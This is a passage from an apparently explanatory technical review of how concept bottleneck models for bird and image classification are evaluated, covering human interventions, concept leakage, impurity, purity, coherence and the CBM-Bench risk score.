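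The gain also depends on which attributes a person corrects. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, halving the species error on CUB took 43 corrections in random order, but 12 when the attributes with the least certain predictions came first. A large gain isn't always a good sign, because corrections can't help a model that already predicts every concept correctly.

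### Corrections that give away the species

Each species in CUB has its own list of 112 class-level labels, so a person who corrects every attribute has in effect told the model the species. *A Closer Look* reports that correcting them all cut the species error to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs where the labels don't determine the answer, about 29 per cent of the answers were still wrong after full correction.

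An independent CBM would reach the same perfect score on CUB if its concept predictor produced random numbers, because the corrections would overwrite all of them. The end of the curve therefore tests only the labels and the label predictor. Even five corrections could identify one species out of 200 if each ruled out two thirds of those remaining.

Some of these "corrections" also contradict the photograph. Most of CUB's black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones. *A Closer Look* found that for those birds, an intervention reduced the error only when it changed the colour to black. Someone who correctly reported white underparts could push the model towards the wrong species.

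Setting hidden attributes to 0 causes the opposite problem. A black tern whose wing is hidden gets the value "absent" for "black wing", which is false for the species. *A Closer Look* applied this rule to photographs on which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so there was nothing to correct, yet the error rose to more than seven times its original level. Koh and colleagues call their results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species vary, but the zeros may have made the results look worse than they should.

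More recent interventions can reveal the answer even more directly. The model in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes a caption describing a bird, then classifies the bird from the caption. The researchers intervened by adding the concept ranked highest for the true species, which requires already knowing the species. This raised accuracy on the 20 species that the model most often got wrong from 41.7 to 55.5 per cent.

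### Corrections that describe the photograph

A fairer test uses labels for each image. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each CUB test photograph, which increased accuracy from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent. The changes fixed 61 per cent of the errors but made 10 per cent of the correct answers wrong. Shuffling which concept each label referred to reduced accuracy to 53.5 per cent, so the gain depended on raising the right scores. But this control can't show whether the model originally computed those scores from the right part of the bird.

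Collins and colleagues compared corrections based on the original workers' answers with corrections based on averages for each species. The species averages worked much better. This could be because they contain fewer mistakes or because they reveal more about the species, but the comparison can't separate these explanations.

They also gave a CEM the new answers from their 89 volunteers. Some of these answers corrected the model's species prediction, but others made a correct prediction wrong. Even when an idealised procedure used the true species to choose the most helpful answer at each step, accuracy rose quickly and then fell somewhat as the less helpful answers were added. The models handled the volunteers' probabilities poorly, and many of the photographs were unusually hard.

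The best evidence on real users comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 342 people to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. They chose photographs that clearly showed all six of the model's concepts, such as "striped chest", and checked the labels by hand. Each person saw ten photographs, and the model was right on eight.

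| Help from the model | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Predicted species | 79% |
| Predicted species and concepts | 82% |
| Predicted species and concepts that people could edit | 83% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the predicted species.

People who could edit the model's concepts changed 33 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. They identified 88 per cent of the birds correctly when they made at least one change, and 79 per cent when they made none. About a third of this group never edited anything. The rest identified 86 per cent correctly, a barely significant advantage over people who saw only the predicted species (p = 0.049).

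People who chose to edit may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out people who never edited did not change the results in a parallel study of phishing emails. But motivation might matter more for unfamiliar birds than for familiar emails. Editing did not improve accuracy in the email study, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective.

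Neither study varied the model's concept accuracy, so they can't show whether more accurate concepts would have helped people more. They do show that simulating a person who corrects everything is unrealistic, because real people left two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) compared a more accurate model with a less accurate one. Among lay users, interventions raised accuracy only with the less accurate model, which left more to correct. The researchers did not conclude that interventions directly improve accuracy.

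### Scoring the whole curve

An intervention curve shows task accuracy after each additional group of corrections. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, reduce it to two numbers. If I(i) is the accuracy after i of n groups, they are

AUC = (1/n) · Σᵢ I(i)

NAUC = (1/n) · Σᵢ [I(i) − I(i−1)] = [I(n) − I(0)] / n

This AUC is the average accuracy along the curve, unlike the AUC used earlier for ranking photographs. The intermediate values cancel in the NAUC sum, so NAUC depends only on where the curve starts and ends. A model that gets much worse halfway and then recovers can have the same NAUC as one that improves steadily.

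Galliamov and colleagues compared a joint CBM with two versions that also penalise how much information the concept scores carry about the image. They then replaced some of CUB's concepts with random ones. The table gives the average accuracy along the curve.

| Concepts replaced | CBM | With penalty IB_B | With penalty IB_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 64.6 |
| 8 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 60.1 |
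| 16 | 50.7 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| 32 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 51.2 |
| 64 | 32.1 | 30.5 | 29.3 |

The top row is further evidence that concept accuracy doesn't determine the effect of corrections. The three models' concept accuracies were 95.6, 96.1 and 95.8 per cent, but their curves differ by more than ten points. Corrupted concepts lower the average, as they should, but concept accuracy should also fall when the labels are random, so this doesn't make the curve a better detector of bad concepts.

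The model with IB_B identified 72.7 per cent of the birds without corrections, and Galliamov and colleagues describe its accuracy as rising steadily with each group corrected. The average along that curve should then be at least 72.7 per cent, but it is 65.6. Either the curve falls somewhere, or the two figures come from different set-ups.

NAUC is even less reliable here. It fell steadily for the ordinary CBM as the number of random concepts grew, but for the model with IB_B it fluctuated and peaked at 0.0985 with 64 random concepts, when it should have been near its lowest.

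Another option is to deliberately set concepts to the wrong values, which should make a model's answers worse if the model uses its concepts. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), giving every concept the wrong value hurt a CEM less than it hurt the model proposed in the paper, which suggests that the CEM relies more on information outside its concept probabilities. The wrong values can't reveal the species in the usual way, because they point away from the right answer.

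### Exchanging parts between models

If "black wing" means the same thing in two separately trained models, one model's label predictor should be able to use the other's concept scores. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by training five joint CBMs from different random starting points and swapping their concept predictors. Combining model a's label predictor f_a with model b's concept predictor g_b gives the model f_a(g_b(x)).

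The test used CUB and synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. For the shapes, it also involved lowering λ, the weight on concept errors in training.

| Data | λ | Task accuracy, own parts | Task accuracy, exchanged parts | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 1 | 70.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| Shapes | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Shapes | 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| Shapes | 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

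On CUB, exchanging parts lowered classification accuracy by only half a point. On the shapes, at the lowest λ, the original models were nearly perfect, but the exchanged ones did no better than guessing among the five classes. Each model had learned its own encoding of the classes, which the other models' label predictors couldn't use. Exactly four of the ten concepts apply to each picture, so marking every concept absent would give 60 per cent concept accuracy, and the models scored below even that.

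Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained one concept predictor with five label predictors at once, each given a random selection of the concepts. This makes a private code harder to maintain. With λ at 0.1, accuracy after an exchange rose from 26.1 to 48.6 per cent with this method.

The result on CUB supports the claim that concept scores have a stable meaning across models, at least when training gives the concept labels enough weight. But much of this stability follows from high concept accuracy, because two concept predictors that each match 95.7 per cent of the same labels must agree with each other on at least 91.4 per cent. In the table, exchange works where concept accuracy is high and fails where it is low, so the experiment has no case in which the two measures disagree. The exchange test does have the practical advantage of needing no concept labels for the test images.

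The test also doesn't show that the "black wing" score depends on the wing. All five concept predictors learned from the same photographs and labels, so they may all have learned to infer the wing's color from the head. Their scores would then be interchangeable even though none of them depended on the wing. The failures on SUB, where birds have one attribute swapped, suggest that such shared shortcuts are a real possibility. To check for them, one could exchange parts between models trained on different sets of labels, or test the exchanged models on SUB.

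Models can also differ widely on a single photograph even when average agreement is good. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five models gave "grey leg" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Their combined prediction was a shiny cowbird, another dark bird.

### Changing the background

TravelingBirds is Koh and colleagues' dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Each species' background changes between training and testing, so a model that has learned to recognise robins by the sky behind them will fail when they appear on grass.

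| Model | Task accuracy, original CUB | Task accuracy, TravelingBirds | Concept accuracy, original CUB | Concept accuracy, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.5% | 37.3% | – | – |
| CBM, joint | 80.1% | 51.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% |
| CBM, sequential | 75.7% | 50.4% | 96.6% | 92.8% |
| CBM, independent | 76.0% | 51.8% | 96.6% | 92.8% |

The CBMs did much better than the ordinary classifier. Koh and colleagues attribute this to several species sharing each concept. After their filtering, at least ten species have each attribute, so "black wing" appears against at least ten types of background during training, and no single background reliably predicts it.

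Concept accuracy was a poor guide to how much task accuracy the CBMs lost on TravelingBirds. It fell by about 4 points, while task accuracy fell by 24 to 28. Even so, the joint model's concept errors rose from 3.5 per bird to nearly 8. Koh and colleagues describe TravelingBirds as a toy experiment and don't expect every set of concepts to protect against every change.

Later results suggest that misleading backgrounds may not be the only problem. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) tested ProbCBM, a model that predicts a probability distribution for each concept, on three versions of CUB with altered backgrounds. ProbCBM identified 60 to 61 per cent of the birds in each version, including one called "black". Galliamov and colleagues list 71.8 per cent for ProbCBM on ordinary CUB photographs, though the figures come from different papers and may not be fully comparable.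 If the "black" version simply removes the scenery, a misleading background can't explain the low score on it.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), a CEM was significantly less accurate on images with added noise than on clean ones, even after a simulated expert had corrected every concept. Concept accuracy could not have revealed this problem, because the corrected concept probabilities were all right. The CEM's vectors still carried information from the image, which noise can distort. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

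A plain CBM reached the same accuracy on clean and noisy images once all its concept scores were overwritten with the correct values. This is expected, because the model then no longer uses the image.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose MixCEM to keep the useful extra information without the poisoning. It represents each concept by a fixed vector, the same for every image, plus a part computed from the image. It multiplies the image-specific part by 1 − H(p̂), where p̂ is the concept's predicted probability and H is the uncertainty of that prediction, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for a probability of 0.5. About 92 per cent of the image-specific part remains at a probability of 0.99, and none remains at 0.5. MixCEM was more accurate than strong alternatives on both familiar and altered images, with and without corrections. The method relies on the model becoming less certain when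 an image is unusual, so it gives little protection if the model is confidently wrong.

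## Which other measures test whether concepts are meaningful?

Concept accuracy rounds every score to yes or no, and for a CEM it ignores the vectors that the label predictor uses. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that examine a concept's whole representation, which is the score or vector that the model passes to the label predictor.

Many of these measures use entropy, written H, which is the uncertainty about a value in bits. A concept that applies to half of the photographs has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that applies to a fifth of them has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Mutual information, I(A; B), is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A.

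### Do similar representations have the same label?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept alignment score along with the CEM. For each concept, a clustering algorithm sorts the test photographs into groups with similar representations. The homogeneity of the groups is

h = 1 − H(label | group) / H(label)

where H(label | group) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the group is known. The alignment score averages h over all concepts and over many numbers of groups, from two up to the number of test photographs.

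Suppose five of ten birds have a black wing. One group contains four of them and one other bird, and a second group contains the other five birds. Knowing a bird's group leaves 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it has a black wing, so h is 0.28. If each group contained only birds with a black wing or only birds without one, h would be 1.

The score can detect a CEM whose "black wing" probabilities are accurate but whose vectors mainly reflect something else, such as the background. If the labels are class-level, however, it can't detect vectors that mainly reflect the species, because all photographs of one species have the same label and groups based on species are therefore perfectly homogeneous.

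A meaningless representation also scores well above 0. When every photograph has its own group, h is 1 for any representation. When the groups are random pairs and the concept applies to half of the photographs, h is about 0.5. So the 58.4 per cent that Park and colleagues measured under heavy label noise may be closer to the effective bottom of the scale than it looks.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define the score for ordinary CBMs as well as CEMs, by clustering the CBMs' logits. This counters Galliamov and colleagues' objection that the score is tuned for CEMs and doesn't extend to other models. They also make a better objection, that the score doesn't measure whether the concepts help when a person corrects them.

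### Does one concept's score reveal other concepts?

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduced two impurity scores. To calculate oracle impurity, one trains a small network for each pair of concepts to predict the true label of concept j from the model's representation of concept i. The AUCs of these networks form a matrix, π(ĉ, c). A second matrix, π(c, c), contains the AUCs for predicting concept j from the true label of concept i. For k concepts, the score is

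(2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

where the bars mean squaring all the differences, adding them up and taking the square root.

For example, black wings and black tails often occur together, so the true label for one might predict the other with an AUC of 0.80. If the model's score for one predicts the other with an AUC of 0.95, the extra 0.15 suggests that the score contains information about both. The oracle impurity would be 0.21 if these were the only two concepts, the gap were the same in both directions and there were no other errors.

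Niche impurity tests whether the representations of a group of other concepts together predict a given concept. It can detect information that is spread too thinly across concepts to show up when they are compared in pairs.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports serious problems with both oracle impurity and niche impurity. Hard, independently trained CBMs, which cannot leak by the paper's definition, had oracle impurities similar to those of soft models that leaked heavily. Oracle impurity also varied so much between repeated calculations that it often couldn't distinguish two models. Niche impurity was very high for hard models and tended to be lower for models with more leakage.

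Parisini and colleagues were promoting a rival measure, but results from Galliamov and colleagues on CUB suggest the same conclusion. The table gives impurity out of 100. IntCEM is a CEM trained to respond well to interventions.

| Model | Oracle impurity | Niche impurity | Oracle impurity without the most predictive half of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, independent | 3.8 | 65.2 | 14.3 |
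| Soft CBM, joint | 4.7 | 66.3 | 16.3 |
| Soft CBM, joint, with penalty IB_B | 2.0 | 62.3 | 13.3 |
| IntCEM | 8.7 | 75.4 | 20.9 |

Oracle impurity separates IntCEM from the others, but the hard independent CBM and the soft joint CBM differ by less than one point, with standard deviations of about half a point. In the last column, the independent CBM's impurity nearly quadruples when concepts are removed. This is harder to explain as leakage, because independent training never uses the species error and so doesn't reward encoding species information in the remaining concepts.

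One reason hard models don't score 0 may be that the formula can count ordinary mistakes as impurity. It squares the differences, so the impurity also rises when a concept score predicts other concepts worse than the true label does.

### How much does a concept score reveal about the species?

Parisini and colleagues propose measuring leakage directly. Their concepts-task leakage, or CTL, for concept i is

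CTLᵢ = max( 0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y) )

The score ĉᵢ should provide some information about the species y, because the true concept cᵢ does too. Only information beyond what cᵢ provides counts as leakage. The marsh finch and the hill finch from earlier both have a black wing, so the true label doesn't distinguish them. Their soft scores of 0.7 and 0.9 distinguish them completely, so the CTL is 1. Rounding both scores to "present" reduces the CTL to 0.

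A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much two concept scores reveal about each other with how much their true labels do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )

CTL and ICL can distinguish between models that have the same accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft CBMs on synthetic pictures of 3D shapes, and both reached perfect concept and task accuracy. When given the true concepts, one model's label predictor scored 67 points lower on task accuracy than a label predictor trained on those concepts, while the other model's scored no lower. CTL and ICL were both clearly higher for the first model.

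Across many CBMs trained on CUB, CTL had a correlation of 0.72 with this loss, compared with 0.67 for ICL and 0.44 for oracle impurity. On a set of skin photographs, the correlations were 0.49, 0.41 and −0.06. CTL outperformed oracle impurity in all eight test settings, but ICL did slightly worse than oracle impurity in three, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their measures systematically outperform it. Even a correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation in the loss between models.

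CUB's class-level labels create a problem for CTL. The species determines each label, so I(cᵢ; y) equals the label's entropy, H(cᵢ). A hard score can't contain more information about the species than its own entropy, which is about equal to H(cᵢ) if the model predicts "present" as often as the labels do. CTL is then close to 0 whatever part of the bird the score depends on.

The CTL changes if the workers' original answers replace the class-level labels. For an attribute that 20 per cent of species have, a model that reproduces the class-level label perfectly has a CTL of 0, because its score and the label each carry 0.72 bits of information about the species. The workers' answers carry only about 0.15 bits, by the earlier estimates of how often workers marked present and absent attributes. Measured against those answers, the same score has a CTL of about 0.07, which is the difference of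 about 0.57 bits divided by the 7.64 bits needed to identify one of 200 species.

But the workers' answers can also make leakage look too large. A model that recognised black wings more reliably than the workers did would reveal more about the species than their answers do, and CTL would count the extra information as leakage.

CTL also measures one concept at a time. Suppose the scores for "black wing" and "striped tail" always agree for one species and always disagree for another, but each is "present" half the time for both species. Neither score alone helps identify the species, so both have a CTL of 0, even though the two scores together identify it.

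For CEMs, a low CTL on the concept probabilities is weak evidence that little information leaks, because the label predictor uses the vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that giving concept errors more weight in training removed leaked information from the probabilities but increased the information about other concepts in the vectors. On CUB, the vector that a correct intervention selects contained more species information than the vector it discards. Some of a CEM's improvement after a correction may therefore come from that extra information.

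### Does each concept have its own score?

Alshami and colleagues introduced a purity measure in CBM-Bench, their November 2026 suite of measures. It starts from the variation of information between a true concept C and a model's score S:

VI = H(C | S) + H(S | C)

The variation of information (VI) between a score and a true concept is 0 if each determines the other. The measure converts VI to an agreement, 1/(1 + VI), and finds the two scores that agree best with each true concept. Purity is the best agreement minus the second-best, averaged over concepts.

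If "black wing" and "long beak" each apply to half of the birds, independently of each other, a perfect score for either concept has an agreement of 1 with that concept. Its VI with the other concept is 2 bits, which gives an agreement of 1/3. The purity is the difference between the two agreements, 0.67. It would be lower if one score responded to both attributes.

Purity also depends on how common the concepts are. The next table shows what perfect predictions would score if all concepts were independent and equally common.

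| Share of images with each concept | Purity of perfect predictions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.59 |
| 9% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.14 |

Two rare concepts are both absent from most images, so they agree on most images even if they are unrelated. Alshami and colleagues found lower purity on the two object-part datasets than on CUB, and they attribute this to the datasets. Part of the reason may be that many object parts are rare.

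Purity doesn't measure whether a model's concepts have the right names. If a model swapped "red light" and "pedestrian" every time, each true concept would still have one perfectly matching score, so purity would be as high as for a correct model. A score that always gave the opposite of the right answer wouldn't lower purity either.

Alshami and colleagues found that hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets. If purity is calculated from unrounded soft scores, the calculation itself produces part of this difference, because variation in confidence increases H(S | C) even if it contains no information about any other concept.

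### Do the regions behind a concept look alike?

Semantic coherence, also new in CBM-Bench, tests whether a concept score depends on similar-looking regions in different images. The method uses DINOv2, a network that turns images into general-purpose visual features, to compute features at each position in an image. It then averages these features into one vector per image, giving the most weight to the pixels that stand out in the concept's heat map. Coherence is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of images that have the concept.

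If the map for "striped tail" highlights a tail in one photograph and water in the next, the vectors should differ and coherence should be low. But if the map always highlights the head, the vectors would be similar and coherence would be high. Alshami and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted regions can be consistently wrong, for example by covering the whole object.

The measure also inherits the weaknesses of heat maps, and it lacks a clear baseline. Even two random regions from bird photographs would be somewhat similar. Calculating coherence for random regions of the same size would show how much of a 50 per cent score comes from the concept.

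### Which concepts does the answer depend on?

Output completeness measures how task accuracy changes as concepts are removed or added. A concept's utility is the average change in the true species' logit when the concept's representation is set to zero. One test deletes concepts from most to least useful, and another starts with none and adds them in the same order. The result of each test is the average accuracy over the curve traced as concepts are deleted or added.

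If a model identifies 70 per cent of birds, but only 20 per cent without its five most useful concepts, its answers depend on a few concepts that a person could inspect. If it still identified 65 per cent without them, the evidence would be spread over many concepts, and a short explanation would leave most of it out.

The test doesn't check what the concepts mean. If a "black wing" score actually identified a group of species, deleting it would still lower accuracy sharply. Setting a representation to zero also has different effects in different models. For a yes-or-no score, zero means "absent". For a logit, it means a probability of 0.5, and for a CEM's vector, it has no obvious meaning.

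The order of insertion also reveals part of the answer, because the utilities are calculated separately for each true species. The ordinary CBM in CBM-Bench correctly identifies 70 per cent of birds with all its concepts, but its average accuracy along the insertion curve is 74.2 per cent. At some point on the curve, it must therefore be more accurate with only some of its concepts than with all of them. This can happen because the first concepts inserted matter most for the true species.

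### CBM-Bench compares the measures on the same models

Alshami and colleagues calculated CTL, purity, coherence and completeness for six models on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. They also used two tests described earlier, the Energy Pointing Game and SUB. The autoregressive CBM predicts concepts one after another, and the two stochastic CBMs model how concepts vary together. The table shows results on CUB, and its pointing game scores use Grad-CAM.

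| Model | Scores | Task accuracy | Pointing game | Coherence | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Soft | 70% | 0.28 | 50% | 0.097 | 0.742 |
| CEM | Soft | 73% | 0.40 | 51% | 0.465 | 0.708 |
| Minimal CBM | Soft | 74% | 0.26 | 46% | 0.114 | 0.785 |
| Autoregressive CBM | Hard | 72% | 0.38 | 49% | 0.088 | 0.719 |
| Stochastic CBM, amortised | Hard | 73% | 0.37 | 52% | 0.071 | 0.738 |
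| Stochastic CBM, global | Hard | 73% | 0.34 | 51% | 0.074 | 0.726 |

The best model depends on the measure. The CEM has the highest pointing game score but the worst deletion and insertion results. The minimal CBM has the best insertion result but the lowest pointing game and coherence scores. The rank correlation between the pointing game and insertion, calculated from these figures, is −0.94, so the two rankings are almost exactly reversed. With Guided Grad-CAM, it is −0.43. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the choice of measure can make either the CEM or the minimal CBM look best.

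Coherence scores barely differ between the models. Five of the six are within three points of each other, and the spread between training runs is one to three points.

Alshami and colleagues conclude that hard models have purer concepts and almost no leakage, while soft models are often more accurate at the task. On CUB, accuracy differs little, with hard models identifying 72 to 73 per cent of the birds and soft models 70 to 74. On Pascal-Part, hard models reach only 52 to 70 per cent, compared with 80 to 83 for soft models, and the gap on PartImageNet is far larger.

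A shortage of concepts explains most of the gap on PartImageNet, but not all of the gap on Pascal-Part. On Pascal-Part, the two stochastic CBMs had the same concept accuracy, 96 per cent, but task accuracies of 70 and 52 per cent. The concepts can therefore support a task accuracy of at least 70 per cent, so the weaker model must have lost accuracy for another reason. Alshami and colleagues note that hard models can be difficult to train.

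### Adding the measures into one risk score

To summarise how safely a person can correct a model's concepts, Alshami and colleagues define an intervention risk:

Risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − Purity)

EPG is the pointing game score. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and 3, and lower is better. Alshami and colleagues call the total a heuristic that doesn't replace the individual terms. They defend equal weights as a transparent default and suggest that users with a particular application choose other weights before testing.

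Equal weights don't give the three parts equal influence, because some vary more than others. The choice of heat map can also affect 1 − EPG more than the choice of model does. For the ordinary CBM on CUB, 1 − EPG is 0.72 with Grad-CAM and 0.35 with Guided Grad-CAM, a difference of 0.37, while the range across all six models with Grad-CAM is 0.14. If the purity calculation uses unrounded soft scores, the risk penalises softness twice, once through CTL and once through purity.

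A bigger problem is that intervention risk ignores the label predictor. Koh and colleagues' independent and sequential CBMs differ only in their label predictors, so they should have the same intervention risk, yet correcting concepts helped the independent model more.

Alshami and colleagues don't compare the risk with the results of actual interventions. They could do this with the models they already trained by correcting the concepts and checking whether the models with the lowest risk improve most. Of the three parts, only CTL has passed such a test, in experiments by Parisini and colleagues.

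### How would a perfect species lookup score?

If the species lookup described earlier never mistook one species for another, its concept accuracy would be 100 per cent and its concept alignment score would be 1. Its oracle impurity, CTL and ICL would all be 0. Its purity would be the highest possible for a model with perfect predictions.

Output completeness wouldn't reveal the lookup either, because the model's scores would be the same as those of a model that inspected every attribute. Coherence might even be high if the model always recognised the species from the head. The model would fail only if someone checked where its scores came from, hid part of the bird, or swapped an attribute, as SUB does.

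Measures based on concept labels are less independent of concept accuracy than they seem, because the same flaw in the labels affects them all. Reporting five of them for CUB therefore doesn't provide five separate checks.

### What can people check without concept labels?

Output completeness needs only the final labels. Alshami and colleagues adapted coherence for models that find their own concepts and proposed a visual polysemanticity score for the same models. This measure takes the 15 images that score highest for a concept and tests whether their influential regions form one visual cluster or several. If a concept responds to both beaks and twigs, the regions should form two clusters.

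In a study with 45 people and 60 concepts, this score had a correlation of 0.51 with human judgements. An older measure, which uses a vision-language model to describe the regions, had a correlation of 0.18. The reported p-values, 0.023 and 0.002 respectively, need clarification before anyone relies on this comparison, because the larger correlation should have the smaller p-value if both cover the same 60 concepts.

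Another approach is to train the same model design several times and compare the predictions. If two models give different yes-or-no answers for the same concept and photograph, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 20 per cent of photographs, their average error rate is at least 10 per cent, which can be calculated without labelling any photographs.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because two unrelated models that each answer "present" for 20 per cent of photographs would agree on 68 per cent of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. If two models with that 20 per cent rate agreed on 92 per cent of photographs, kappa would be 0.75.

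Comparing models is especially useful for neuro-symbolic predictors, because two models may use different reasoning shortcuts. Models A and B from the driving example predict different concepts in two of the four situations, so comparing them would show that at least one is unreliable.

The comparison fails if training favours the same shortcut every time, since models that all treat pedestrians as red lights will agree with each other despite being wrong. BEARS reduces this risk by encouraging disagreement among its networks. Bird models trained on the same class-level labels could also share a shortcut. Comparing them would therefore be more informative if one of the models had a different view of the image, as the patch network does.

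### What should a paper report?

The October 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues recommends reporting four things alongside task accuracy:

- how accurately a probe predicts the species from the frozen concept scores, and how far the model's own accuracy exceeds the probe's
- for models with concept vectors, how much species information those vectors contain
- how accurately a classifier predicts the species from the human concept annotations alone
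- for models with spatial concept maps, whether the scores come from the right body part or respond when someone hides it

The perfect species lookup would pass the first two checks, because its scores fully explain its answers. The third would raise a warning, because its species accuracy would be far above the 37.5 per cent that the workers' annotations support. The fourth could detect the lookup directly. The recommendation limits that check to models with spatial maps, but hiding a body part works for any model, and Saralajew and colleagues did it with a CEM.

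The list doesn't include interventions, which the audit did not test. A paper that presents correctable concepts as an advantage should also report what happens when people correct them.

Parisini and colleagues independently recommend a check similar to the third. Before building a concept model, they would train several classifiers on the true concepts to see whether those concepts are enough for the task. Their classifier identified every bird in CUB, which is possible only because class-level labels give each species its own list of attributes. The audit's best classifier, trained on the workers' answers for the same 112 attributes, identified 37.5 per cent of the birds. The result of this check therefore means little unless the paper also states which labels the classifier used.
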